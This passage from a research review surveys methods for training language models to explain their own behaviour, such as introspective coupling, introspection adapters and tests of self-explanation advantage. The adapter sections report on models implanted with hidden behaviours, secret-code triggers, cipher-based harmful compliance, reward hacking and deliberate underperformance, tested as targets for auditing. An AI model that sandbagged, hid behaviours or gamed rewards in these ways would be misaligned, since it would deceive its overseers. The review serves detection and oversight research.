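The attribution work predicted that models would give explanations typical of their training data when a prompt is unfamiliar. Qwen3-8B's open-ended explanations fit this prediction. Its training explanations all contained at least one supported cause, often something in the prompt, and in a short question a planted hint is the obvious candidate. But Opus, which had no such training, named the user's opinion as the cause in every personal conflict, so language models may tend to name the most noticeable feature even without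 such training. The unusable redactions in Doi and colleagues' experiment support the prediction more clearly, if those models did keep using the format they had learned.

The larger Qwen model instead fell back on its habits from before training. Before training, it predicted that removing the cue would change its answer in none of the personal conflicts, and after training it predicted a change in only about 6%. The true share was 50%, the same as in its training claims.

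Cues mattered equally often in training and testing, so these experiments can't show what happens when the rates differ. To test that, researchers would have to vary how often cues matter while keeping everything else the same. AUROC wouldn't be enough, because it measures only the order of the predictions, and a model that overestimates every influence can still rank them correctly.

There is less evidence on rare causes. CHIVE leaves out behaviours that occur in less than 30% of responses. It also counts a claim as true only if the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, so an edit that eliminates a behaviour with a 40% rate doesn't qualify. Karvonen and colleagues set these limits to reduce sampling noise and would like to include less frequent behaviours. CHIVE can still include rare causes, because a phrase that appears in one prompt in 100,000 could produce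 the same odd response every time.

Many of the causes that CHIVE finds are specific to one prompt, like the phrase about being hooked on acceptance, so the trained models' success on new investigations suggests they don't need to have seen the exact cause before. They may still need to have seen causes of the same type, such as misleading names or ambiguous wording. None of these studies breaks down accuracy by how common each type of cause was in training, so the prediction that models will miss rare causes is untested.

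## What happens when the model being explained changes?

Training a language model to explain itself can also change its answers, but the labels still describe the model as it was before training. Based on the attribution work, the trained explanations should also describe the old model, although they may be less out of date when the explainer shares weights with the model it explains.

Belinda Li lists three ways to handle changes in the model being explained: regenerate the labels continuously, regenerate them periodically, or keep the old ones and hope the model's behaviour doesn't shift much. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested the third option, which takes the least work, in *Introspective Coupling*.

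### Old labels with a penalty on drift

Their main experiments train Qwen3-8B on labels from its own original behaviour, and add a penalty when its answers drift. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

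The first term is the usual cross-entropy for an explanation $e$ of a question $q$. The second term covers ordinary prompts $x$, with and without the cue. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments.

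The penalty reduces drift without eliminating it, so some prompts end up with two different correct explanations. Suppose the original model answers B with a hint and A without it. The old label is "would change to A". If the trained model answers A both times, the correct explanation of its current behaviour is "would not change". Guo and colleagues checked which of the two the model's own explanation matched, using three tasks:

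| Task | Cue | Explanations that matched current behaviour, where old and current differed |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint that names an answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements of Reddit posts | An instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Requests the model may refuse | A description of the user | 63% |

Choosing between the old and current labels at random would give 50%, so the preference is strong on the first two tasks and modest on the third. Refusals are also harder to explain, because the label depends on a whole written response instead of one letter or verdict. Across all the exam questions, the explanations matched current behaviour about 88% of the time and the old behaviour 78.5% of the time. The researchers call this effect introspective coupling and also found it in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

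Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one on all three tasks, as predicted. Behaviour had also drifted much further. On the exam questions, both answers (with and without the hint) still matched the original model's for about 54% of training prompts, compared with 86% with the penalty. Nearly all of this drift was in the answers to prompts with the hint, and it happened within the first 1,000 training steps.

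To test whether the model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the trained model's explanations and behaviour. The copy matched that model's labels 78.5% of the time, the same as the first model's score on the original labels, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The trained model also predicted both changed and unchanged answers with F1 above 88, so it wasn't giving the same reply every time.

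### How explanations could follow behaviour

The exam task suggests that a model can tell how its answer would change without the hint by using its current weights to work out what it would answer. If training has changed that no-hint answer from A to C, the same calculation now gives C, even though the old label was A. An attribution network that receives only the text cannot do this, because its weights are separate from the target's.

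This would also explain why the penalty matters. Training favours relying on the model's own answers only while those answers predict the labels well. Once the model's behaviour drifts far from the labels, the model can lower its loss more by learning the labels separately.

Guo and colleagues looked for shared computation with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one prompt into another. They paired prompts with the same hint but different correct explanations, since removing the hint changed the answer to only one of them. They then copied activations at one layer and one token position at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the output towards that of the source prompt:

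$$\text{shift}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, the model's raw score for an output. If the logit is 2 for the target prompt, 6 for the source prompt and 3 after patching, the shift is 0.25.

Across positions, the shift in the model's answer and the shift in its explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. Positions that affect the answer also tend to affect the explanation, and training with the penalty strengthens this link.

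The evidence is weaker for the answer without the hint, which the proposed mechanism depends on most. The researchers repeated the analysis for that answer and found a positive correlation when patching from "change" prompts into "no change" prompts, but none in the other direction. This second test is noisier because the patched tokens differ between the prompts, and the researchers can't explain the asymmetry.

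### How closely must the labels match?

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they regenerated the labels at every step, making a chosen share correct for the model's current behaviour and the rest random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than its old behaviour. At 60% and below, the match with both current and old behaviour collapsed.

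Label noise alone shouldn't produce a threshold at this level. If a model has answered B with a hint, the four possible explanations are no change or a change to A, C or D. If 60% of the labels are correct and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong explanation makes up about 13% of the labels. The correct explanation would still be the most common label, so random errors should do little harm.

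The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, probably explains the discrepancy. This test used a rate five times higher than the main experiments. At the usual rate, noisy labels did little harm even when far fewer than 60% were correct, so the researchers raised it to make the noise have an effect. With larger steps, each wrong label changes the model more, and the errors are harder to average out. Noise therefore seems to explain the threshold only when combined with the higher learning rate.

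The test is also weaker evidence of coupling than the main experiments. Its correct labels describe the current model, so a model that learns them will explain its current behaviour better than its old behaviour. The collapse at 60% doesn't show that the model went back to describing its old behaviour either, because the match with old behaviour collapsed too. The test does show that a model can learn to explain itself after drifting far from its starting point. Only about half of its behaviour still matched the original model, whatever the share of correct labels.

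In a more demanding test, Guo and colleagues replaced a growing share of Qwen3-8B's labels with Llama-3.1-8B's, while the penalty kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53% of the exam questions. Even when trained on Llama's labels alone, Qwen gave explanations that matched its own current behaviour better than Llama's, although the match with its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

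This result is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%, since Qwen's behaviour matched Llama's only about 55% of the time throughout. It also qualifies the prediction that self-explaining models learn systematic errors in their labels. Llama's labels are systematically wrong about Qwen, but Qwen may be unable to predict Llama's answers from the question. If so, the errors are effectively random for Qwen, and its own answer remains the best available predictor of the label.

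Two other experiments count against the proposed explanation:

- **Learning rate:** With the original labels kept fixed, higher learning rates made behaviour drift further from them. Coupling should then have weakened, but the gap between the match with current behaviour and the match with old behaviour grew.
- **Size of the update:** The researchers also trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small add-on. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how complex a change it can make. Coupling was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256. Behaviour drifted less at every rank than with full training, so too much drift can't explain why the smaller adapters failed.

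The gap can grow without stronger coupling. Suppose that when old and current behaviour differ, explanations match current behaviour 79% of the time and old behaviour the other 21%. If the two differ on 20% of prompts, the overall gap is 0.20 × 58 ≈ 12 percentage points. If they differ on 50%, it is 29 points, even though the 79/21 split is the same. Even so, the effect survived a large disagreement with the labels, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. *Introspective Coupling* states in its conference abstract that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay similar to behaviour, but the full paper calls agreement an important factor and treats the learning-rate result as an open problem.

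### Changes that come from other training

Developers would want a model's explanations to reflect whatever else it learns. Guo and colleagues tested this with invented exam questions, such as one about how to classify a "sorvian crystal", with four made-up names as options. They trained Qwen3-8B on arbitrary answers to these questions while also training it on explanations, but only for real exam questions. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints on the invented questions 90.5% of the time. A model with the same explanation training that had never seen the invented questions predicted these effects at chance level.

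The model scored 79.8% on new invented questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations. These questions have no right answer, so the model picks almost at random without a hint and follows the hint when there is one. The hint matches the model's own choice about a quarter of the time, so always predicting a change would be right about 75% of the time on whether the answer changes, but the score also requires the right letter. The result shows that the model can work out its own arbitrary choice even when the prompt contains a hint for a different one. These questions barely test whether the model can tell influential hints from harmless ones, because nearly every hint that disagreed with its choice was influential.

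The researchers also mixed explanation training with four more ordinary datasets, including chatbot conversations and replies rewritten in a warmer tone. All four changed the model's behaviour on the original tasks, and each time its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old. The model mostly kept its general abilities. Combining refusal explanations with web text caused the largest losses, lowering scores by about 7 percentage points on a truthfulness test and 5 on school mathematics.

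These explanations all concern a single prompt, and each model trained on one kind of cue. The prediction was better supported in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked models about general habits, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict these records, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute its answer to one prompt while explaining it, but no single run contains its average behaviour across many situations. On their account, training can only store that average as a fact, which becomes outdated when the behaviour changes.

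A model's reports can also lag behind its behaviour when they are not trained directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats the experiment with invented decision-makers on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training it only on choices. After 1,000 steps, the model scored 0.82 on the choices, but its reports of its preferences scored about 0.25 for faithfulness. After 3,000 steps, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who questioned the model after 1,000 steps would have learned little about the preferences it was already acting on.

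Self-reports did follow a change and its reversal in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). After fine-tuning made the models broadly harmful, they described themselves as more harmful. These self-assessments moved back after further training made the models safer.

### One adapter for many altered models

Researchers can include changes to the model in the explainer's training data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of the same model, each to bring up a different hidden topic only after a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any copy, made it name its topic. On 100 new copies, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. The adapter also worked when new copies used an invisible character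 instead of a code. However, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a copy had learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this design to a wider range of behaviours. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 682 altered copies in eight categories. One copy downplays fire risks, for example, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change that creates copy $i$, and $A$ the introspection adapter, training minimizes

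$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\bigl[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a general question about unusual behaviour and $y$ is a first-person description of what copy $i$ does. Only $A$ changes during training. The labels therefore stay valid, and removing the adapter restores the copy's ordinary behaviour. Because many copies receive the same question but need different answers, the adapter can't succeed by learning one answer per question. It has to use the effect of $\Delta_i$ on the model's internal activity.

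After this stage, the researchers used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. They then tested the adapter on models whose behaviours came from different kinds of training:

| Test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a behaviour: an investigating agent names it within ten guesses | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models that obey harmful requests in a cipher: correct behaviour among five guesses | 57.8% | Not given |
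| A model with 52 habits that exploit a flawed reward: habits it admits | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that deliberately underperform: replies that claim this | 33.0% | 15.8% for models that don't |

The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models in the first row, but its descriptions are often incomplete. Its descriptions of the model with 52 habits never included the goal behind them, which was to earn a high reward. Its descriptions of the cipher models included the fact that they obey harmful requests but always left out the cipher.

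The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When a model has no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to describe one from its own training data, especially when attached to the original model. Similarly, it often described the underperforming models as answering questions on some subject badly unless the user gave a password. The adapter's training copies behaved this way, but these models did not. This supports the prediction that explainers fall back on typical explanations when a case is unfamiliar. The 33.0% is only about twice the false-alarm rate, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of the same kind for comparison.

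*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a small follow-up from August 2026, describes another way to produce false reports, which is to write a misleading opening for the model's reply. The adapter almost always continued such an opening with a false confession. The original model did much the same without the adapter, so the adapter may not have caused this weakness, but it didn't remove it.

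An adapter trained on differences might also miss behaviours that were there from the start. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on copies of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without labelling that behaviour. The model then described it in 8% to 10% of replies, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behaviour after training the adapter. Without an adapter, the rate was zero.

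In all these tests, somebody had implanted the behaviour on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how fine-tuning had changed their responses to harmful requests. An adapter then had to make each model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. They compared a standard adapter with one that receives the effect of fine-tuning as a separate input, and with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. For models based on Qwen3-14B, the shares of correct answers were:

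| Test cases | Always the most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Adapter with separate input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter did no better than always giving the most common label, although it spread its correct answers more evenly over the three classes. Separating out the effect of fine-tuning helped on Qwen3-14B, but on Gemma3-12B the resulting adapter reached only 51.9%, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common label. These adapters can therefore follow some unplanned changes, but an auditor would need to know in advance which kinds of harm to train them on.

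## Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

Based on the attribution work, another model trained on the same labels should explain the target as well as the target explains itself, unless shared internals help. The standard test for language models is to train two explainers, one that starts as a copy of the target and one that is a different model, on identical data about the target. If the copy explains the target better, researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

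If Qwen explains itself better than Llama explains Qwen, Qwen may simply be better at explaining any model, so researchers also swap the roles and check whether Llama explains itself better than Qwen explains Llama.

Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour. If the model explains itself better than another model could, that would be a reason to accept the risk. Otherwise, a separate explainer would do as well, as with attribution networks, and would leave the target model unchanged. That explainer could also be a stronger model or one that an outside auditor controls.

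### Evidence for an advantage

Li and colleagues ran the test in both directions on their hint task and on activation patching, where the explainer predicts the effect of swapping in activations from another sentence.

| Target | Explainer | Hint: fully correct | Hint: change or no change (F1) | Hint: letter correct | Patching: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% | 64.0% |
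| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% | 41.7% |

Each target was its own best explainer on every measure. The researchers worded the hint differently for each target, so the hint scores aren't comparable between targets, but both explainers of a given target saw the same prompts.

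A model's ability to read its own activations seems to be only part of why it does well on the patching task, where the explainer receives the inserted activations as input. When Li and colleagues left the activations out, Qwen's score on itself fell from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama reached with them. Qwen can still work out its original answer from the sentence alone, and that answer is the correct prediction whenever patching changes nothing.

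A third task is to describe directions in a model's activations. At each word, the activations form a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler components, can find directions in the space of these vectors that each tend to respond to one kind of input. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description might be "city names". Li and colleagues inserted such directions from Llama-3.1-8B into an explainer's input in place of a word, and trained the explainer to reproduce their descriptions from a public database.

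They tested the explainers on new directions of the same kind, on whole activations, and on the difference between the activations for two sentences. The last two kinds of vector were absent from training. For the new directions, a language model judged how well the descriptions matched the database. For the other two, the score measures how well a description predicts where the vector is active. All scores are out of 100. The similarity column compares each explainer's activations with the target's on the same text.

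| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to target | New directions | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the nearest training direction | None | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

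Similarity to the target model predicted success better than size did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter target, especially on unfamiliar vectors. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed a learned conversion from the target's format to its own. The table shows its results when that conversion was trained in advance to align the two models' activations. When the conversion started from random values, the larger model scored only 12.6 on whole activations, so much of its disadvantage came from converting between the two formats.

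The gap between explainers also grew on unfamiliar inputs. Qwen was about 6 points behind the target on new directions and almost 29 points behind on whole activations, where it did worse than looking up the nearest training direction. Explainers that perform similarly on familiar inputs can therefore differ much more on new ones, even when trained on the same labels.

Sharing internals also reduced the amount of data needed. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

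These results don't show that being the same model matters, though. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did as well as the target on all three tests. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on new directions, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. A closely related model with better general skills can therefore explain a model better than the model explains itself.

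### Evidence against

*Would this change your answer?* ran the same test with the same two models and found no advantage for a model explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 yes-or-no claims about how prompt edits affect Qwen, and on the same number about Llama. They tested each explainer on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims. For both targets, the other model did as well as the target itself. All four explainers approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and only read the conversations.

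The test comes from Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), which also had mixed results. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations was more accurate than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues note that, in experiments with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, Binder and colleagues found no such advantage for predicting a hint's influence.

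In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. A self-advantage did appear when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, so the result depends on the pair of models. They conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining its own behaviour.

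### What could explain the conflict

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that self-advantages may be fragile, or that a broad task may need more training data before an advantage can appear, because both explainers first have to learn the target's general habits. Karvonen and colleagues' training sets were almost twice the size of the one Li and colleagues used for their hint task, but covered far more varied behaviour. The second explanation is plausible, although in the task of describing directions the advantage was largest when data was scarce.

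The design of the tasks suggests another explanation, though these papers didn't test it. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the prompt contains the question and the hint but not the target's answer, and the explainer must name the answer the target would give without the hint. When Qwen is the target, it can answer the question itself, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. In the other study, both explainers see the whole conversation, including the target's response, and must judge how an edit would affect a long reply. A model can't easily work that out in a single step, even for its own reply.

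Li and colleagues' detailed scores fit this explanation. Qwen followed nearly every hint that disagreed with its own choice, so knowing that choice was usually enough to get both parts of the explanation right. At explaining Qwen's answers, Qwen beat Llama by 16.5 points on whether the answer changed and by 19 points on the letter. Llama followed its differently worded hint much less often, so knowing its own answer helped less with the first part. At explaining Llama's answers, Llama beat Qwen by only 2.9 points on that part, compared with 7.5 on the letter. If Binder and colleagues' hint task was more like the first part, a model may have had little advantage in explaining itself.

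Llama's score on Qwen also looks like what it would get by explaining itself. In a similar experiment by Guo and colleagues, the correct explanations for the two models agreed about half the time, so a Llama that explained itself perfectly would be right about Qwen that often. The Llama trained on Qwen's labels reached 58.1%.

For an explainer, seeing the target's response may matter less than being able to compute what the question asks for. Zeng and colleagues' published example questions show the original and edited prompts but not the model's answers, yet the self-advantage was still inconsistent. Their cross-model test asked for the probability that an answer would change, which depends on many sampled answers and is harder to compute than a single letter.

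*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* seems at first to show that a model has a large advantage in explaining itself, even when every explainer sees the response. The observer, which shares Qwen3.6-27B's weights, averaged an AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

However, GLM-5.3, an outside model with no training on Qwen's behaviour, scored 0.828 on the same conversations. It lacks privileged access too, so that lack can't explain why the two trained outsiders did so much worse. They scored especially low, between 0.52 and 0.63, at spotting replies in which the assistant falsely claimed to be human or to have run code. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these, since the evidence is usually easy to see. The training or the answer format probably didn't suit the two outsiders, so their scores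 make the self-advantage look larger than it is. The gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 is a better measure of that advantage, but it reflects both shared weights and training.

A smaller test in the same paper is closer to Li and colleagues' hint task. The explainer sees only a user's message and chooses the description that fits the reply Qwen will give. If the user asks for a joke, the options include "opens with a greeting" and "starts with the joke's first line".

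| Explainer | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Observer | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 58% |
| GLM-5.3, untrained | 48% |
| Other model trained on the observer's data | 43% |

Even without training, Qwen predicted its own replies better than either of the other two models did. We would expect this if a model can draw on the reply it is about to write.

The studies differ in their models, training data and questions, so comparing them can't show whether a model explains itself better than another model could. A cleaner experiment would use one pair of models and one set of edits. It would test the explainer with and without the target's response, both on predicting whether the answer changes and on predicting the new answer.

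### Access or good prediction?

Belinda Li expects models to explain themselves better than other models could for many kinds of explanation, though she considers the extent of this advantage an open question. She argues that a model has direct access to its own computations, whereas a separate explainer has only the information it receives. The separate explainer must also learn to translate the target model's representations into its own, which takes more data.

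Her case also includes benefits that could justify self-explanation even if another model were equally accurate. Users could ask a self-explaining model follow-up questions in the chat they are already using. With a separate explainer, they might get one reason from the chatbot and a different one from the explainer. She hopes users could also correct the model through its explanations, for example by telling it to stop taking their gender into account.

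Her definition of privileged access is stricter than the usual test. The other model gets equal resources for training and use, as well as access to the target's inputs and outputs. Llama could therefore run Qwen without the hint and see its answer. If Qwen's lead in the hint task comes from working out that answer itself, the lead wouldn't count as privileged access.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar objection to Binder and colleagues' positive result, and notes that they had acknowledged it. A model could compute the response it would give and then report a property of that response, which the paper calls self-simulation. This can produce accurate explanations without requiring the model to observe how it reached an answer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can access internal variables that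 outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Self-simulation alone wouldn't establish this version of the hypothesis.

Other evidence suggests that models often describe themselves using information available to anyone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. After writing a sentence that was meant to be "crazy", a model usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as well.

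Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-advantage when they asked twelve models about their general habits, which are averages that self-simulation does little to help predict. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well as asking a model about itself. When the models instead saw records of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28.

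Among models without special training, Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model does explain itself better. A model's own explanations helped readers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Reasoning models may have an unfair advantage because they can draw on their private reasoning, but the effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. The readers were models from outside both families, so the effect didn't come from readers better understanding explanations from their own family. However, the other explainers hadn't been trained on the target model's behaviour, and such training might have closed the gap.

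Similarity between models could account for many of the positive results. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no benefit from being the same model beyond this similarity. Lindsey agrees that models are better at predicting themselves and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned concepts, but he doesn't think these results show that models are aware of their own processing.

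Similarity to the target model can help attribution networks too. Covert and colleagues' image explainer benefited from starting with the classifier's weights, and the classifier didn't need any self-awareness for this to work. If similarity is also what helps language models, developers could train a copy or close relative of the target as the explainer and keep most of the advantage without changing the model that people use.

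## When is it better to rerun the model than to ask the explainer?

An attribution network saves computation only if people request enough explanations to repay the cost of its labels. For restaurant reviews, 5,000 labels take about 255 hours (918,600 seconds) to compute. The network then needs about 0.05 seconds per review, while KernelSHAP with 200 samples needs 3.47. Leaving out the time to train the network, it breaks even after

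$$n=\frac{918{,}600}{3.47-0.05}\approx 269{,}000$$

reviews. This comparison is hard on the network, because 200 samples give much less accurate scores. The table repeats the calculation for other methods, using the times and accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured. The time for three random orders is an estimate, 3/25 of the time for 25 orders.

| Alternative to the network | Seconds per review | Rank correlation with the reference | Reviews needed to break even |
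|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.47 | 0.24 | 269,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33.40 | 0.51 | 28,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | about 22 | 0.60 | 42,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 123.29 | 0.70 | 7,500 |

Sampling three random orders is the fairest comparison, because it is about as accurate as the network, which scores 0.61. But the network reached that score with roughly four times as many labels, which would raise the break-even point to about 170,000 reviews. A company that explains every decision of a stable classifier could pass that number quickly, but a researcher who wants to understand 500 reviews should run the sampling. The count also restarts whenever someone retrains the classifier. Speed can still justify the network if a user is waiting for the explanation.

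### Asking about a known cue

Rerunning the model is better when the question is whether one known hint changed an answer. Running the prompt again without the hint takes about as much compute as asking the model for an explanation, and the result doesn't depend on how accurately the model can explain its own behavior.

Asking the explainer saves more reruns when the behaviour varies from run to run. *Would this change your answer?* uses 30 responses per edit for its test data, so one trained prediction replaces about 30 reruns. But Qwen3-8B's training data cost $26,000, which would also pay for nearly 14,000 thorough investigations at about $1.90 each. Cheaper investigators lower both costs. Qwen3.5-397B produced successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus.

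Self-explanations could save more reruns by narrowing down what to test. Suppose a prompt has 20 features that might have caused a behaviour. Testing each one with 30 reruns takes 600 runs. If the model outputs three candidates and the real cause is among them, testing those takes only 90. The model might also output a cause that was not among the original 20. Open-ended self-explanations are still unreliable, but if each suggestion is tested before it is believed, a wrong one wastes only 30 runs.

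### Detecting and repairing bad attributions

Research on attribution networks offers ways to decide which predictions need more computation. *CXPlain* (2019) trains several explainers, each on a random resample of the training data. It reports the median score for each feature and uses the spread between explainers as a confidence interval.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, also repair the predictions that look unreliable. They estimate a network's error in two ways:

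- **Disagreement:** They train 20 explainers with different random seeds and average the variance of their scores over the features.
- **Learned error:** They train another network to predict the squared gap between the explainer's scores and scores from sampling.

Let $\hat\phi(x)$ be the explainer's scores for an input $x$, $\tilde\phi(x)$ the scores from fresh sampling, and $s(x)$ the estimated error. The selective explanation is

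$$\phi_{\text{sel}}(x)=\begin{cases}\hat\phi(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le t\\[2pt] \lambda\,\hat\phi(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde\phi(x) & \text{if } s(x)>t\end{cases}$$

The threshold $t$ sets how many inputs get extra sampling. If sampling 12 random orders for a 100-word review takes 1,200 runs, sampling only the 20% of reviews with the least reliable explanations takes about 240 runs per review, averaged over all reviews.

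The weight $\lambda$ depends on the estimated error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group held-out inputs with similar values of $s(x)$ and find the weight that brings each group closest to a separate sampled estimate. If the explainer's squared error is $E$, the sampling error is $N$, and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight is $N/(E+N)$. With $E=0.02$ and $N=0.06$, $\lambda$ is 0.75, and the blend has an error of

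$$0.75^2\times0.02+0.25^2\times0.06=0.015$$

The blend is more accurate than either estimate alone, even though the sampled scores are three times worse than the explainer's.

In one review, a customer called a pizza "better than most chain pizza" but "not amazing on the cheese", and the classifier labelled the review negative. The explainer missed "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "better than". Combining its scores with fresh sampling correctly highlighted "not amazing" and cut the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

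The error estimates also worked across whole datasets. The table compares the explainer's average squared error on all test inputs with its error on the half that looked most reliable:

| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On the two text datasets, the learned error predictor found bad explanations almost as well as sorting them by their true error did. For the 20% of restaurant reviews with the least reliable explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues blended the explainer's scores with scores sampled from 12 random orders, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.2 to more than 0.3. On news and toxic text, replacing the explainer's scores with the sampled ones made the explanations worse, but blending the two still reduced the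 error.

These methods can miss errors. Twenty explainers trained on the same biased labels, such as deletion effects in place of Shapley values, can all produce the same wrong score. Squared error and rank correlation don't always flag the same inputs. The experiments cover only Shapley values for tables and text classifiers, and the training, calibration and test inputs all come from the same datasets, so the threshold and the weights could be wrong for a new domain.

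*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) points out that *CXPlain* didn't examine how consistent its explanations are under distribution shift. The 2020 paper's method trains an error predictor alongside the classifier. The predictor's error estimates rose steadily as photographs were corrupted more severely, and they were high for unusual handwriting from a new set of digits. But the predictor estimates the classifier's errors, and a classifier can be right about an image whose attribution is wrong. No published study appears to have tested whether disagreement among explainers, or among self-explaining models, predicts bad attributions under distribution shift.

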